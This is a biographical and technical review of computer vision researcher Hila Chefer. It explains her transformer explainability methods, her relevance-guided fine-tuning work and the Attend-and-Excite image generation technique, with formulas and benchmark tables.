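# Hila Chefer: career and research, from explaining transformers to training video models

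## Studies, research posts, honours and teaching

Hila Chefer is a computer vision researcher who studies how large neural networks work internally and uses her findings to correct and improve them. Her first papers presented methods for estimating which parts of an image or text a network's prediction depends on. Most of her later papers are about networks that generate images and video. She earned her doctorate at Tel Aviv University and has worked in research groups at Google, Meta and Black Forest Labs, the German company that develops the FLUX image generators.

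Chefer was due to join Tel Aviv University in October 2026 as an Assistant Professor, a rank that Israeli universities call Senior Lecturer. She announced the move on her personal website in May 2025 and invited prospective lab members to write to her. The last dated statement about her employment is the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Self-Flow* (2026), a notice for a talk on 14 May, which describes her as a Research Scientist at Black Forest Labs and an incoming Assistant Professor at Tel Aviv. It is therefore unclear whether she started in October as planned and whether she is keeping the Black Forest Labs job alongside the academic one. The announcements also do not specify which school of the university she was to join, though the obvious guess is the School of Computer Science and AI, where she did her doctorate.

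### Master's research and doctorate

Chefer's published work starts in December 2020 with a paper on explaining the predictions of transformers. A second paper on the same problem followed in March 2021. Much of her later work reuses the ideas in these two papers.

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models and many vision models. It works on tokens, which are the units that make up its input: pieces of words in a text, small square patches in an image. A common vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches and adds one extra token that collects information for the final classification. The network keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. In every layer each token draws information from all the tokens, in proportions that the network computes afresh for each input. To do this it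 derives three vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight with which token $i$ draws on token $j$ is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for any one token add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The full table of weights $a_{ij}$ is the attention map.

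Attention maps have at least two problems as explanations of a network's answer. The first is that someone has to decide how to combine them. The standard base-size vision transformer computes 12 maps in parallel in each of its 12 layers, which makes 144 maps for one image, and with 197 tokens each map holds 38,809 weights. The second is that a weight measures how much information moved, not whether that information counted for the answer, against it, or not at all. Even if the classification token draws heavily on the patches that show a dog's face, the face may not be why the network answered "dog".

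The gradient helps with this second problem. It measures how much, and in which direction, an output changes when an internal value changes slightly. If raising one attention weight by 0.01 raises the score for "dog" by 0.02, the gradient of that score with respect to that weight is about 2. If the score falls, the gradient is negative. Both of Chefer's early papers combine attention maps with gradients, so the same image can yield different explanations for "dog" and "cat".

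Both papers also carry an acknowledgement that Chefer's contribution was part of research for a Master's thesis at Tel Aviv University. Later biographies tell this differently. ELLIS Unit Jena's *Dr. Hila Chefer*, the page for a guest lecture at the University of Jena in Germany, credits the PhD with "the de facto leading methods for Transformer interpretability", and the Weizmann Institute of Science printed the same phrase. (Wording that turns up in two hosts' announcements most likely comes from the speaker, so the "leading" is best read as a self-description.)

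The two accounts can be reconciled, because Chefer's Master's research probably continued into the doctorate with no separate degree in between. Tel Aviv University's *דוקטור לפילוסופיה (Ph.D.) טקס הענקת התואר* (2026), the programme of its doctoral graduation, records that Chefer took the "direct track to the doctorate". The previous year's programme, Tel Aviv University's *דוקטור לפילוסופיה (Ph.D.) טקס הענקת התואר* (2025), lists each graduate's earlier degrees and uses the same phrase where other graduates have a Master's degree. Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Mor Pipek*, the staff directory entry for one of Chefer's co-authors, also goes from a bachelor's degree straight to a direct-track PhD. If so, the biographies have the degree right but blur the timing, since Chefer did the work behind the two founding papers at the Master's stage, before most of what a reader would picture as doctoral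 research.

Chefer wrote the doctorate in Lior Wolf's Deep Learning Lab. In Tel Aviv University's notice congratulating new doctors, *ברכות לדוקטורים/ות החדשים/ות*, the English title of the thesis is "Inside the Black Box: Understanding and Harnessing Internal Representations in Deep Foundational Models". A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks. The Hebrew title in the graduation programme is slightly broader and refers to deep neural networks in general.

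Chefer's PhD can reasonably be dated to 2025 or 2026. Chefer already described it as recently completed on a version of the website whose newest entry is from June 2025, but the university held the ceremony on 16 July 2026. Such a delay seems ordinary, since Sigal Raab and Oren Katzir, the two other doctors the school congratulated in the same notice, also graduated at the 2026 ceremony. The better single date for the end of the research is 2025.

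"Harnessing" in the title of Chefer's thesis matters as much as "understanding". Chefer writes of dissecting models to build tools for "effective model interpretation, correction, and control", and the publication record reflects both aims. The CSAuthors database's bibliography, *Hila Chefer*, has fifteen entries from 2021 to 2025, including one duplicate. The only entries for 2021 are the two explanation papers. The three papers from 2022 include one that trains vision transformers to base their predictions on more sensible parts of the image and one that uses explanations to guide image classification and generation. Most entries from 2023 onwards concern generators. But two of the four entries for 2025 return to explanation, one revising a method of tracing predictions and the other proposing a new way to score such methods, so Chefer has not abandoned interpretability for video.

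These generators are mostly diffusion models. Researchers train them by adding a known amount of random noise to real images and teaching a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over several dozen steps. In a text-to-image model, the prompt guides each step through attention between image regions and words, so the earlier research applies here too. Each word has a map of the regions that draw on it, and a researcher can inspect or change that map while the picture is forming. Attend-and-Excite, which Chefer and colleagues published in 2023, changes these maps during generation to stop the model from leaving out things that the prompt asks for.

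### Google, Meta and Black Forest Labs

During the PhD, Chefer also spent time at Google Research, Google DeepMind and Meta AI. Chefer calls these periods internships, while Reversim, an Israeli conference for software developers, uses "visiting researcher" on its speaker page, *Hila Chefer*. Neither gives dates, but the publication dates of the resulting work give a rough indication. Lumiere, a text-to-video model from the time at Google, appeared in the proceedings of the SIGGRAPH Asia graphics conference in 2024. In May 2025, the machine learning conference ICML accepted VideoJAM, a method from the time at Meta for training video models to produce more believable motion, as a "spotlight", a distinction that Chefer says went to the top 2.6%.

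These stays probably had a considerable influence on the direction of Chefer's research. A university group can analyse a finished image generator, or adjust its behaviour as it runs, on modest hardware, but few universities have the computing power to train a large video model. Chefer moved from explaining other people's models to changing how models learn around the time she gained access to companies that train them.

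By October 2025 Chefer had joined Black Forest Labs, where Reversim lists her on the Fundamental Research team. In a May 2026 talk at the Weizmann Institute of Science, she presented Self-Flow, a training method from her work at the company. It is meant to let a generator learn the meaning of images and other kinds of data without relying on a separate pretrained network.

Wolf worked with Chefer on transformer explanations from the first paper on, and also co-authored Attend-and-Excite and VideoJAM. Daniel Cohen-Or, a professor of computer graphics, co-authored Attend-and-Excite too, as did Yuval Alaluf and Yael Vinker, whose doctorates he supervised. Roni Paiss led *No Token Left Behind*, the 2022 paper on explanation-guided classification and generation, and later worked with Chefer on Lumiere. Mor Geva, who studies the internals of language models, co-authored *The Hidden Language of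 Diffusion Models*, which introduced Conceptor, a method that breaks down what an image generator associates with a word into simpler concepts.

Most of this circle is at Tel Aviv University. The computer science school's staff list, *Our Researchers*, includes Wolf, Cohen-Or and Geva, with Geva listed under the surname Pipek. If Chefer's appointment is in that school, she is back among her supervisor and two of her co-authors, and has a colleague who asks similar questions about text.

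### Honours

ELLIS Unit Jena's biography of Chefer lists three honours: the Fulbright Postdoctoral Fellowship, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Postdoctoral Award, and an award for outstanding PhD students from Israel's Council for Higher Education, which oversees the country's universities. The biography gives no years for the honours, but it dates from between 2025 and the autumn of 2026, because it describes Chefer as working at Black Forest Labs and about to join Tel Aviv.

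The awarding bodies' own lists do not supply the missing years. The Fulbright programme pays for academic exchange with the United States, and its Israeli office publishes each fellow's profile and host university. Chefer is not among the postdoctoral fellows in Fulbright Israel's *Israeli Fellows 2024* (2024) or *Israeli Fellows 2025* (2025). An award for 2026 would explain the absence, as would a fellowship that Chefer turned down before the office drew up its list.

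The Schmidt award is a similar case. It supported Israeli women in mathematics, computer science and two branches of engineering who wanted to do postdoctoral research at a major institution outside Israel. Its stated aim was to bring more women onto the faculties of Israeli universities. Schmidt Sciences' *Israeli Women's Postdoctoral Award* reports more than 75 laureates since 2016 but names only 64, including Geva and Vinker but not Chefer. At least a dozen names are missing, so her absence is only weak evidence that she did not receive the award. The programme is now closed to new applicants.

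Both awards are meant to fund a stay abroad, but it is unclear whether Chefer used them. Her biographies mention no postdoctoral position at a university. They list her doctorate in Wolf's lab, then the research post at Black Forest Labs, and then the professorship at Tel Aviv. The simplest explanation is that she went into industry instead of doing a conventional postdoc, and gave up or postponed one or both awards. However, this is inferred from gaps in the biographies, and short speaker biographies can omit a lot.

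### Teaching and conference work

Chefer's most substantial teaching on record is a 2023 tutorial, "All Things ViTs: Understanding and Interpreting Attention in Vision" ("ViT" is short for vision transformer). Chefer gave it at CVPR, one of the main annual conferences in computer vision, with Sayak Paul, a machine learning engineer then at Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models. According to Chefer's outline, the tutorial covered representation probing, interpretability and attention-based semantic guidance, with both lectures and hands-on demos.

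These topics make a sensible course because each involves doing more with the network's internals than the one before. In probing, a researcher leaves the trained network unchanged and trains a simple classifier on the vectors from one of its layers. If the classifier can recover, say, the position of an object, then the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it. Interpretability methods such as Chefer's address that question by trying to tie a particular prediction to particular parts of the input. Semantic guidance alters a generator's computation partway through so that the picture matches the prompt better. If the picture does improve, this is also some evidence that the researcher interpreted the attention maps correctly.

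Chefer lists recordings of shorter talks, including a seminar at Columbia University on "Transformer Explainability Beyond Accountability", an introduction to transformers and their explanation for a data science group at Microsoft, and a presentation of Lumiere to an Israeli club for research on vision and language. In a more recent lecture, prepared in nearly identical versions for Tel Aviv's computer science colloquium and for Jena, Chefer argues that today's generators still model the world poorly, with errors in spatial relations, physics and motion. In the abstract that ELLIS Unit Jena published, Chefer proposes to analyse leading generators to find out why, and then to present fixes that beat even expensive proprietary models without extra data or a larger network.

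In June 2025 Chefer announced that she would give keynote talks at two workshops at ICCV, another of the field's main conferences, held in Hawaii that October. One workshop was on the future of explainable computer vision and the other on personalization in generative AI, meaning adapting a generator to a particular person, object or style. She would also co-organize the workshops "Long Multi-Scene Video Foundations" and "Structural Priors for Vision".

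## Tracing a transformer's prediction back to its input

When Chefer began this research, the usual way to explain a transformer's answer was to plot one of its attention maps. Researchers took the map from a late layer and read the classification token's weights as scores for the patches or words. Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, uses every layer. For each one it averages the maps of all the attention heads (the parallel maps that a layer computes) and adds the identity matrix $I$, because each token also carries its own vector forward unchanged. It then multiplies the results:

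$$\text{rollout} = (I + M_1)(I + M_2)\cdots(I + M_B)$$

where $M_b$ is the average map of layer $b$, counting back from the output.

This formula doesn't depend on which answer is being explained, so if a photo shows a dog and a cat, rollout gives the same map for "dog" and "cat". It also weights all heads equally, although Elena Voita and colleagues had found in 2019 that heads differ a lot in importance.

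Language researchers were already arguing about whether attention explains anything. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found very different attention weights that led to the same prediction, while Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily weighted tokens often had little effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded by distinguishing plausible explanations, which make sense to people, from faithful ones, which identify what the model used. The dispute never produced a clear winner. In their joint retrospective, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*, Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) headed the two positions "Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation". Chefer's methods fall somewhere between these, since they keep the attention maps but score each weight by its effect on a particular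 answer.

### The first method: relevance and gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, start at the output and work backwards. They give the class they want to explain a relevance of 1 and every other class 0. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method, then shares out the relevance of each value among the values that produced it, layer by layer. Let $c_{ji}$ be the contribution of input $j$ to output $i$, meaning the input's value times the weight that connects the two, and let $R_i$ be the relevance of that output. The input then receives

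$$R_j = \sum_i R_i \, \frac{\max(c_{ji}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(c_{ki}, 0)}$$

so negative contributions count as zero. Suppose three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2 to an output with a relevance of 8. The first gets 6, the second gets 2 and the third gets nothing. The total is still 8, and this conservation of relevance is a large part of LRP's appeal.

Skip connections and attention both complicate this calculation. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output. Suppose the two values are 1,000 and −999, which sum to 1. If that sum has a relevance of 1, the two values receive relevances of 1,000 and −999. These add up to the correct total, but such large numbers can make the calculation unstable. Attention multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input, which can change the total itself. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the two shares of relevance after each such operation,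 so that they add up to the available relevance and neither exceeds it. In the example, each value ends up with about 0.5.

Every attention weight now has both a relevance and a gradient for the chosen class. The rest of the method goes as follows:

1. Multiply each weight's relevance by its gradient.
2. Set the negative products to zero.
3. Average over the heads and add the identity matrix.
4. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, as rollout does.

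The classification token's row then holds one score per patch. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the scores form a 14-by-14 grid, which the researchers enlarge to the size of the image. The gradient makes this map specific to one class. Heads whose weights barely affect the answer have gradients near zero, so they add almost nothing to the average.

### The second method: attention times gradient

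LRP is awkward in practice, since a programmer has to write a custom version of every layer in the network. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, drop it and multiply the gradient by the attention weight itself:

$$\bar{A} = \mathbb{E}_h\left[(\nabla A \odot A)^+\right]$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, the plus sign sets negative results to zero, and $\mathbb{E}_h$ averages over the heads. The relevance matrix $R$ starts as the identity, and each self-attention layer updates it:

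$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} \cdot R$$

Because $R + \bar{A}R = (I + \bar{A})R$, repeating the update through the network gives the same kind of product as before. On an ordinary vision transformer, the two methods differ only in that one uses attention weights where the other uses LRP relevance.

An invented one-layer example shows how relevance can differ from attention. Two heads connect the classification token to two patches, and the rest of each head's attention weight stays on that token.

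| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, weight × gradient | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.18 |
| Head 2, weight × gradient | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Mean attention | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Relevance (mean of positive products) | 0.11 | 0.025 |

Mean attention is higher for patch 2, while relevance is more than four times as high for patch 1 as for patch 2. The example also shows a drawback of discarding negative products. If the method kept them, patch 2 would average −0.065, meaning that on balance it was evidence against the class. The published rule gives it a small positive score instead. The maps are therefore better at showing evidence for an answer than evidence against it.

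The larger contribution of the second paper is to models with more than one kind of token. LXMERT, for instance, answers questions about pictures, and in some of its layers words draw on image regions and regions draw on words. For such a model the method keeps four relevance matrices: text to text ($R^{tt}$), image to image ($R^{ii}$), and one for each direction between them. The first two start as identity matrices. The other two start at zero, because at first neither input contains anything from the other. When words draw on regions, the text-to-image matrix changes by

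$$R^{ti} \leftarrow R^{ti} + (\bar{R}^{tt})^{\top} \cdot \bar{A} \cdot \bar{R}^{ii}$$

The outer factors account for earlier mixing, since by this point each word's vector already contains some information from the other words, and each region's vector contains some from the other regions. The bars over these factors mark a rescaling that gives equal weight to a token's own content and the context it has absorbed. The regions may also have picked up information from the words earlier, so $\bar{A} \cdot R^{it}$ is added to the text-to-text matrix.

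Encoder-decoder models need fewer rules because the encoder influences the decoder, but not the reverse. The encoder processes the input, and the decoder uses the result to build the output. DETR, an object detector of this type, has one decoder token for each object it might report. That token's row in the decoder-to-encoder matrix shows which image regions led to the detection.

### Results in 2020 and 2021

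For the main test, Chefer and colleagues masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels in each of the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, in order of relevance. They measured how often a base-size vision transformer still chose the right class and reported the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels masked. Accuracy should hold up if the least relevant pixels are masked first and collapse if the most relevant are. In a second test, on 4,276 images with outlines of the objects in them, they treated each map as a rough cut-out of the object and measured its overlap with the outlined area, calculated as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

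The baselines included Grad-CAM, which weights a late layer's features by their gradients, and "partial LRP", which uses relevance from only the last attention layer. The last row of the table comes from the second paper, in which Chefer and colleagues repeated the masking test.

| Method | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Overlap with outline, % |
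|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.52 | 34.06 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 43.49 | 41.94 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 50.49 | 19.64 | 57.94 |
| First method | 54.16 | 17.03 | 61.95 |
| Second method | 54.61 | 17.32 | – |

The first paper describes a large margin in the masking tests. That is accurate for raw attention and Grad-CAM, but it overstates the lead over rollout, which was one point in one test and three in the other. The method's clearer advantage is that its maps depend on the class. When the researchers explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, its scores improved to 55.04 and 16.04, while LRP's barely changed. Replacing the gradient with plain attention cut the overlap to 59.88.

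The language test used BERT, an early transformer for text, on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the verdict. The first method's 10 to 80 highest-scoring tokens in each review matched those passages better than any baseline's did. This mostly tests whether the explanations look plausible to people, since BERT may not have relied on the passages that people would pick.

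The two methods score almost the same in the table, which supports the decision to drop LRP. They differ more on models with two kinds of token. Chefer and colleagues tested LXMERT on 10,000 questions about images and found that it kept most of its accuracy after losing more than 80% of the image tokens when the second method chose which ones to remove. With DETR, they turned the maps into object outlines on 5,000 photos. The second method reached an average precision of 13.1, against 7.2 for an adapted version of the first and 0.1 for rollout. But to get usable numbers, they had to leave out small objects and lower the overlap that counts as a match from 0.5 to 0.2. With a stricter threshold, the second method did only two to three times better than chance.

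### Later tests and rival methods

Masking can mislead because a photo full of holes is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier may change its prediction because of the holes rather than what they hide. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) later showed that classifiers can change their predictions when random pixels are removed, even if most of the content is still visible.

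Their alternative is to repaint the removed parts. They erase the most relevant 10% to 50% of the patches and use the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the gap with the classifier's second choice of class. If the map correctly marks the patches that mattered, the classifier should switch to that second choice. A switch to any other class scores zero. A successful switch scores higher if the new evidence lies in the repainted area or in places already marked as relevant in the original map for the second class.

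A useful metric should at least separate real explanation methods from random maps. Cohen and colleagues measured this separation on a scale from 0 to 1. For a vision transformer, repainting scored 0.57 and deleting pixels 0.19, but blurring them did about as well as repainting. The new metric made a larger difference for older kinds of network. When it disagreed with the older metrics, participants in a 22-person study overwhelmingly preferred the maps it ranked first, which is again evidence of plausibility. The metric is also partly circular, because the maps of the method under test help set the weight of each success. It covers only classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognizably, which for this transformer were 704 of ImageNet's 1,000.

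The results from 2020 and 2021 may therefore partly reflect how networks react to damaged images, though every method in the table was tested with the same damage. This is one reason to be careful with the phrase "de facto leading methods" in Chefer's biographies. Reversim uses the more modest "notable contributions". The phrase is reasonable as a description of use, since lecture slides from Politecnico di Torino (2026) still cover both of Chefer's rules alongside rollout.

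The claim is harder to defend if it is about accuracy, and some of the evidence against it comes from a paper Chefer co-authored. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) calls the first method "a breakthrough in the field" but names AttnLRP as the state of the art. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published AttnLRP in 2024, with new propagation rules for attention.

However, the main experiments in *Revisiting LRP* compare only with AttnLRP, so they do not show whether or how far Chefer's two methods have fallen behind. An indirect comparison favors her second method. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) applied it to DeiT-base, another vision transformer, and reported 61.6% overlap on the outlined images. Bakish and colleagues report 50.1% for AttnLRP with the same type of model and image set. Differences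 in set-up could explain some of this gap, and the overlap test rewards maps that cover the whole object, whether or not the network used all of it. Arguably, Chefer's methods led in 2021 and remain standard, and the best method now depends on the test.

*Revisiting LRP* mainly argues that every LRP-based method for transformers, including Chefer's first, ignores positional information. A transformer has no built-in representation of token order, so designers have to supply one. Some models add a position vector to each token's vector at the start. Others, including the LLaMA language models, rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Earlier rules give all the relevance to the token's content, while Bakish and colleagues split it between content and position. If content contributes 3 to some entry of a token's vector and position contributes 1, a quarter of that entry's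 relevance goes to position. For rotations, they collect the relevance that arrives at each layer and add up the positive part.

The new rules improve on AttnLRP, but mostly by small amounts. Overlap rises from 50.1% to 51.4% for DeiT-base and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the smallest DeiT model. When the researchers masked the most relevant pixels first, the new rules did slightly worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. In a test where LLaMA 3 answered multiple-choice questions, the score rose from 0.365 to 0.377, and positional relevance alone reached 0.374. In LLaMA, this "positional" relevance comes from the queries and keys, which also carry content, so the result probably doesn't mean that word order almost decides the answers.

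### From explanation to repair

Even a faithful relevance map shows only which parts of an image influenced a prediction, not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights a zebra's flank, the network may have used the stripes, the outline or the colour, and the map would look the same in each case. Kadem and Zheng object more generally that explanations of this kind describe behaviour "without necessarily revealing underlying mechanisms". They put more trust in experiments that switch off individual attention heads and measure what changes.

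Chefer's methods partly answer this objection because they already go further than looking at attention. A gradient predicts the effect of a small change to a weight, and the masking tests change the input directly. Switching off heads is also an imperfect test, as Kadem and Zheng acknowledge, because removing one of two heads that do the same job may change very little. But the objection still holds in one respect, since none of this recovers the computation itself.

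Chefer also answers that a map can be useful without fully explaining the mechanism, if it locates a fault well enough for someone to fix it. Technion's abstract for *Transformer Explainability Beyond Accountability*, whose title matches that of Chefer's Columbia seminar, describes explaining models and then using the explanations to fine-tune them. In an abstract in Voxel51's *Recapping the Computer Vision Meetup* (2023), Chefer acknowledges that applications of explanations beyond accountability and interpretability "remain limited".

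The fine-tuning technique is the subject of the 2022 paper. Chefer and colleagues had found classifiers that took a lemon for a golf ball, apparently because of the grass around it, and a bus for a snowplough because of the snow. They continue to train such a classifier for a short time on a loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, with three terms:

$$L = 0.8\,(2L_{bg} + 0.3L_{fg}) + 0.2L_{cls}$$

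The background term $L_{bg}$ pushes relevance outside the object towards 0, and the foreground term $L_{fg}$ pushes relevance on the object towards 1. The foreground term has a small weight so that the classifier can still rely on a few informative details. The last term raises the network's confidence in the class it already predicts, which helps keep its accuracy from collapsing. The researchers used three images from each of 500 classes, with object outlines from either human annotators or an automatic tool.

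Fine-tuning with human outlines raised accuracy across seven models by an average of 5.8 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photos that classifiers tend to get wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points on ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds and viewpoints, but by only 0.9 points on sketches, which often have no background to ignore. It fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet itself. The automatic outlines worked about as well. On the unfamiliar datasets, accuracy improved about as much for classes left out of the fine-tuning set as for classes in it.

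The gains on new datasets are good evidence that training on a relevance map makes the network rely less on the grass, rather than only producing tidier maps, because the maps play no part in measuring accuracy. Two earlier techniques that penalize gradients in the background helped less. On ImageNet-A, they raised the accuracy of a base-size vision transformer from 16.0% to 17.5% and 18.9%, while the relevance-based loss raised it to 24.1%. The comparison is not quite even, because the earlier techniques were designed for full training and Chefer and colleagues adapted them to fine-tuning. Without the background term, the new method reached only 19.1%, so most of the benefit in this case seems to come from steering the network away from the background.

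The Technion abstract overstates the results by saying the loss "ensures" that the model relies on the relevant parts of the image. The results show a shift in that direction on average, but it varies considerably between classes. For some objects the surroundings are useful evidence, and a classifier that learns to ignore them may get worse at recognizing those objects.

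## Explaining and correcting image generators

The 2022 fine-tuning method used relevance maps to change a classifier's weights. *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) used relevance scores to guide image generation without changing the networks' weights.

They worked with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. Some image editors of the time adjusted a picture until CLIP's score was as high as possible, but that score can depend on only some of the words. Given "A person with purple hair", an editor called StyleCLIP could recolour the shirt and the background instead. Paiss and colleagues used Chefer's 2021 method to compute how relevant each word was to the score, and added a term to the editor's loss:

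$$L_{expl} = -\lambda \, \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} R(s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of words that describe the edit ("purple" and "hair"), $R(s)$ is the relevance of word $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The loss falls as the average relevance of those words rises.

In a study with 46 participants, average ratings out of 5 for the purple-hair edits rose from 1.17 to 2.29 for matching the prompt and fell from 4.13 to 3.51 for preserving the person's identity. Some loss of identity is unavoidable, because StyleCLIP often left the face almost unchanged. The study covered only edits where automatic tuning had switched the new term on, so it doesn't measure the average gain over all edits.

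### How Attend-and-Excite works

Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, went a step further and corrected the generator's own attention. They wanted to fix two failures of Stable Diffusion:

- **Catastrophic neglect:** an object in the prompt is missing. For "a yellow bowl and a blue cat", the model might draw only the bowl.
- **Incorrect attribute binding:** a property attaches to the wrong object or to none, so a bench comes out in the yellow that the prompt gives to something else.

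Stable Diffusion generates an image by removing noise from a latent, a compressed version of the image, over 50 steps. In the cross-attention layers, which connect the image to the prompt, each image region divides a total weight of 1 among the prompt's tokens. An object word such as "frog" can get little weight in every region, in which case the picture will have no frog.

Attend-and-Excite adds a correction to each of the first 25 steps:

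1. Run the network on the current latent and average the cross-attention maps from the layers that divide the image into 16 by 16 regions.
2. Discard the marker for the start of the text, which takes a large share of the weight, and renormalize the other tokens' shares.
3. Smooth the map of each object word by blending each region's value with those of its neighbours.
4. Find each word's highest value, and pick the word for which this is lowest.
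5. Subtract that value from 1 to get the loss.
6. Shift the latent in the direction that reduces the loss, then run the network again to remove noise as usual.

In symbols, with $A_s$ for the smoothed map of word $s$, $z$ for the latent and $\alpha$ for the step size:

$$L = \max_{s}\,\bigl(1 - \max_{i,j} A_s[i,j]\bigr), \qquad z' = z - \alpha \nabla_z L$$

The gradient passes back through the whole network, but only the latent changes. The method requires no retraining because Stable Diffusion can already draw a frog, given a suitable nearby latent. An earlier technique, Prompt-to-Prompt, can multiply a word's attention map by a constant, which strengthens an object where it already appears but does little for one that is not yet in the picture.

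Without smoothing, a high value in one region can lower the loss even when the picture shows only a dog-like outline. By the standard formula for the filter described in the paper, smoothing reduces an isolated region with the maximum weight of 1 to about 0.62, so a word can score close to 1 only if several neighbouring regions respond to it.

At steps 0, 10 and 20, the weakest word must also reach a minimum of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. If it falls short, the method repeats the shift, up to 20 times, because an object that has no region early on will not appear later. The thresholds rise gradually because too many shifts at once can produce a latent unlike those the network was trained on and make the image incoherent. The corrections stop halfway because the layout is settled by then, and later shifts mostly add visual flaws.

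Here is an example for "a cat and a frog" at step 10, where the threshold is 0.5. The numbers are invented.

| Pass | Highest value, "cat" | Highest value, "frog" | Loss | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Shift the latent and repeat |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Shift the latent and repeat |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.46 | Shift once more, then remove noise |

The loss here depends only on the weakest word, so the cat has no direct effect on it. The cat's value still falls slightly, because each region's weight is divided among the words. If it fell below the frog's, the next correction would strengthen the cat.

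No part of the loss deals with colour. Chefer and colleagues argue that colours still match the prompt better because the text encoder has already mixed information from "blue" into the vector for "cat", so when the method restores a missing cat, the cat tends to be blue.

### Tests and limits

Chefer and colleagues built their prompts from 12 animals, 12 objects and 11 colours. This gave 66 pairs of animals, 66 pairs of coloured objects and 144 combinations of an animal with a coloured object. They generated 64 images per prompt with each method. The baselines were Stable Diffusion alone, Composable Diffusion and StructureDiffusion. Composable Diffusion combines separate predictions for the parts of a prompt, and StructureDiffusion processes a prompt's noun phrases separately.

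CLIP can give a picture of a cat a high score for "a cat and a dog". The researchers therefore also scored each object separately and kept the lower of the two scores. On this measure, Attend-and-Excite beat Stable Diffusion and StructureDiffusion by at least 7%. But a hybrid, such as a car shaped like a bird, can also score well on this measure because it resembles both objects. The researchers also had another network caption the images and compared the captions with the prompts. They then asked 65 people which method's images best fitted the prompt, using 30 prompts and four images per method. Each cell below gives the caption similarity, then the share of votes.

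| Method | Two animals | Animal and object | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.767 / 2.3% | 0.793 / 13.9% | 0.765 / 5.7% |
| Composable Diffusion | 0.692 / 0% | 0.769 / 1.7% | 0.759 / 9.8% |
| StructureDiffusion | 0.761 / 7.0% | 0.781 / 6.8% | 0.762 / 7.3% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.806 / 90.7% | 0.830 / 77.6% | 0.811 / 77.2% |

People showed a clear preference for these images, choosing them as the best fit to the prompt among four sets in 90.7% of votes. That share doesn't measure how often the images contained both animals or how realistic they looked. On 40 more complex prompts, the CLIP score rose modestly, from 0.338 to 0.351.

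The correction raised the time per image on an A100 graphics processor from 5.6 seconds to 9.7, or to about 15.4 when the method had to repeat its shifts. It is also limited to what Stable Diffusion can draw. Unusual combinations such as an elephant with a sombrero may look more like paintings than photographs, and when a prompt is far from the training data, shifting the latent can produce an unrelated image. Relations such as "riding on" or "beneath" remain unsolved.

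Chefer and colleagues also claim that the correction makes attention maps better explanations. When the frog is missing, the map for "frog" highlights irrelevant regions, and once the frog appears, the map marks its position. Their evidence is a set of example images.

### Later methods and newer generators

*CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) compared Attend-and-Excite with later guidance methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and on Sana, a newer generator that uses a language model to process the prompt. The comparison used 300 prompts per category, with ten images each. The table lists the Stable Diffusion score first and the Sana score second, and higher scores are better.

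| Method | Colour | Number of objects | Position in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.379 / 0.680 | 0.446 / 0.608 | 0.115 / 0.314 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 0.576 / 0.690 | 0.519 / 0.643 | 0.104 / 0.331 |
| SynGen | 0.715 / 0.802 | 0.449 / 0.607 | 0.120 / 0.312 |
| Predicated Diffusion | 0.663 / 0.721 | 0.521 / 0.615 | 0.128 / 0.330 |
| CCG Diffusion | 0.742 / 0.807 | 0.537 / 0.630 | 0.305 / 0.453 |

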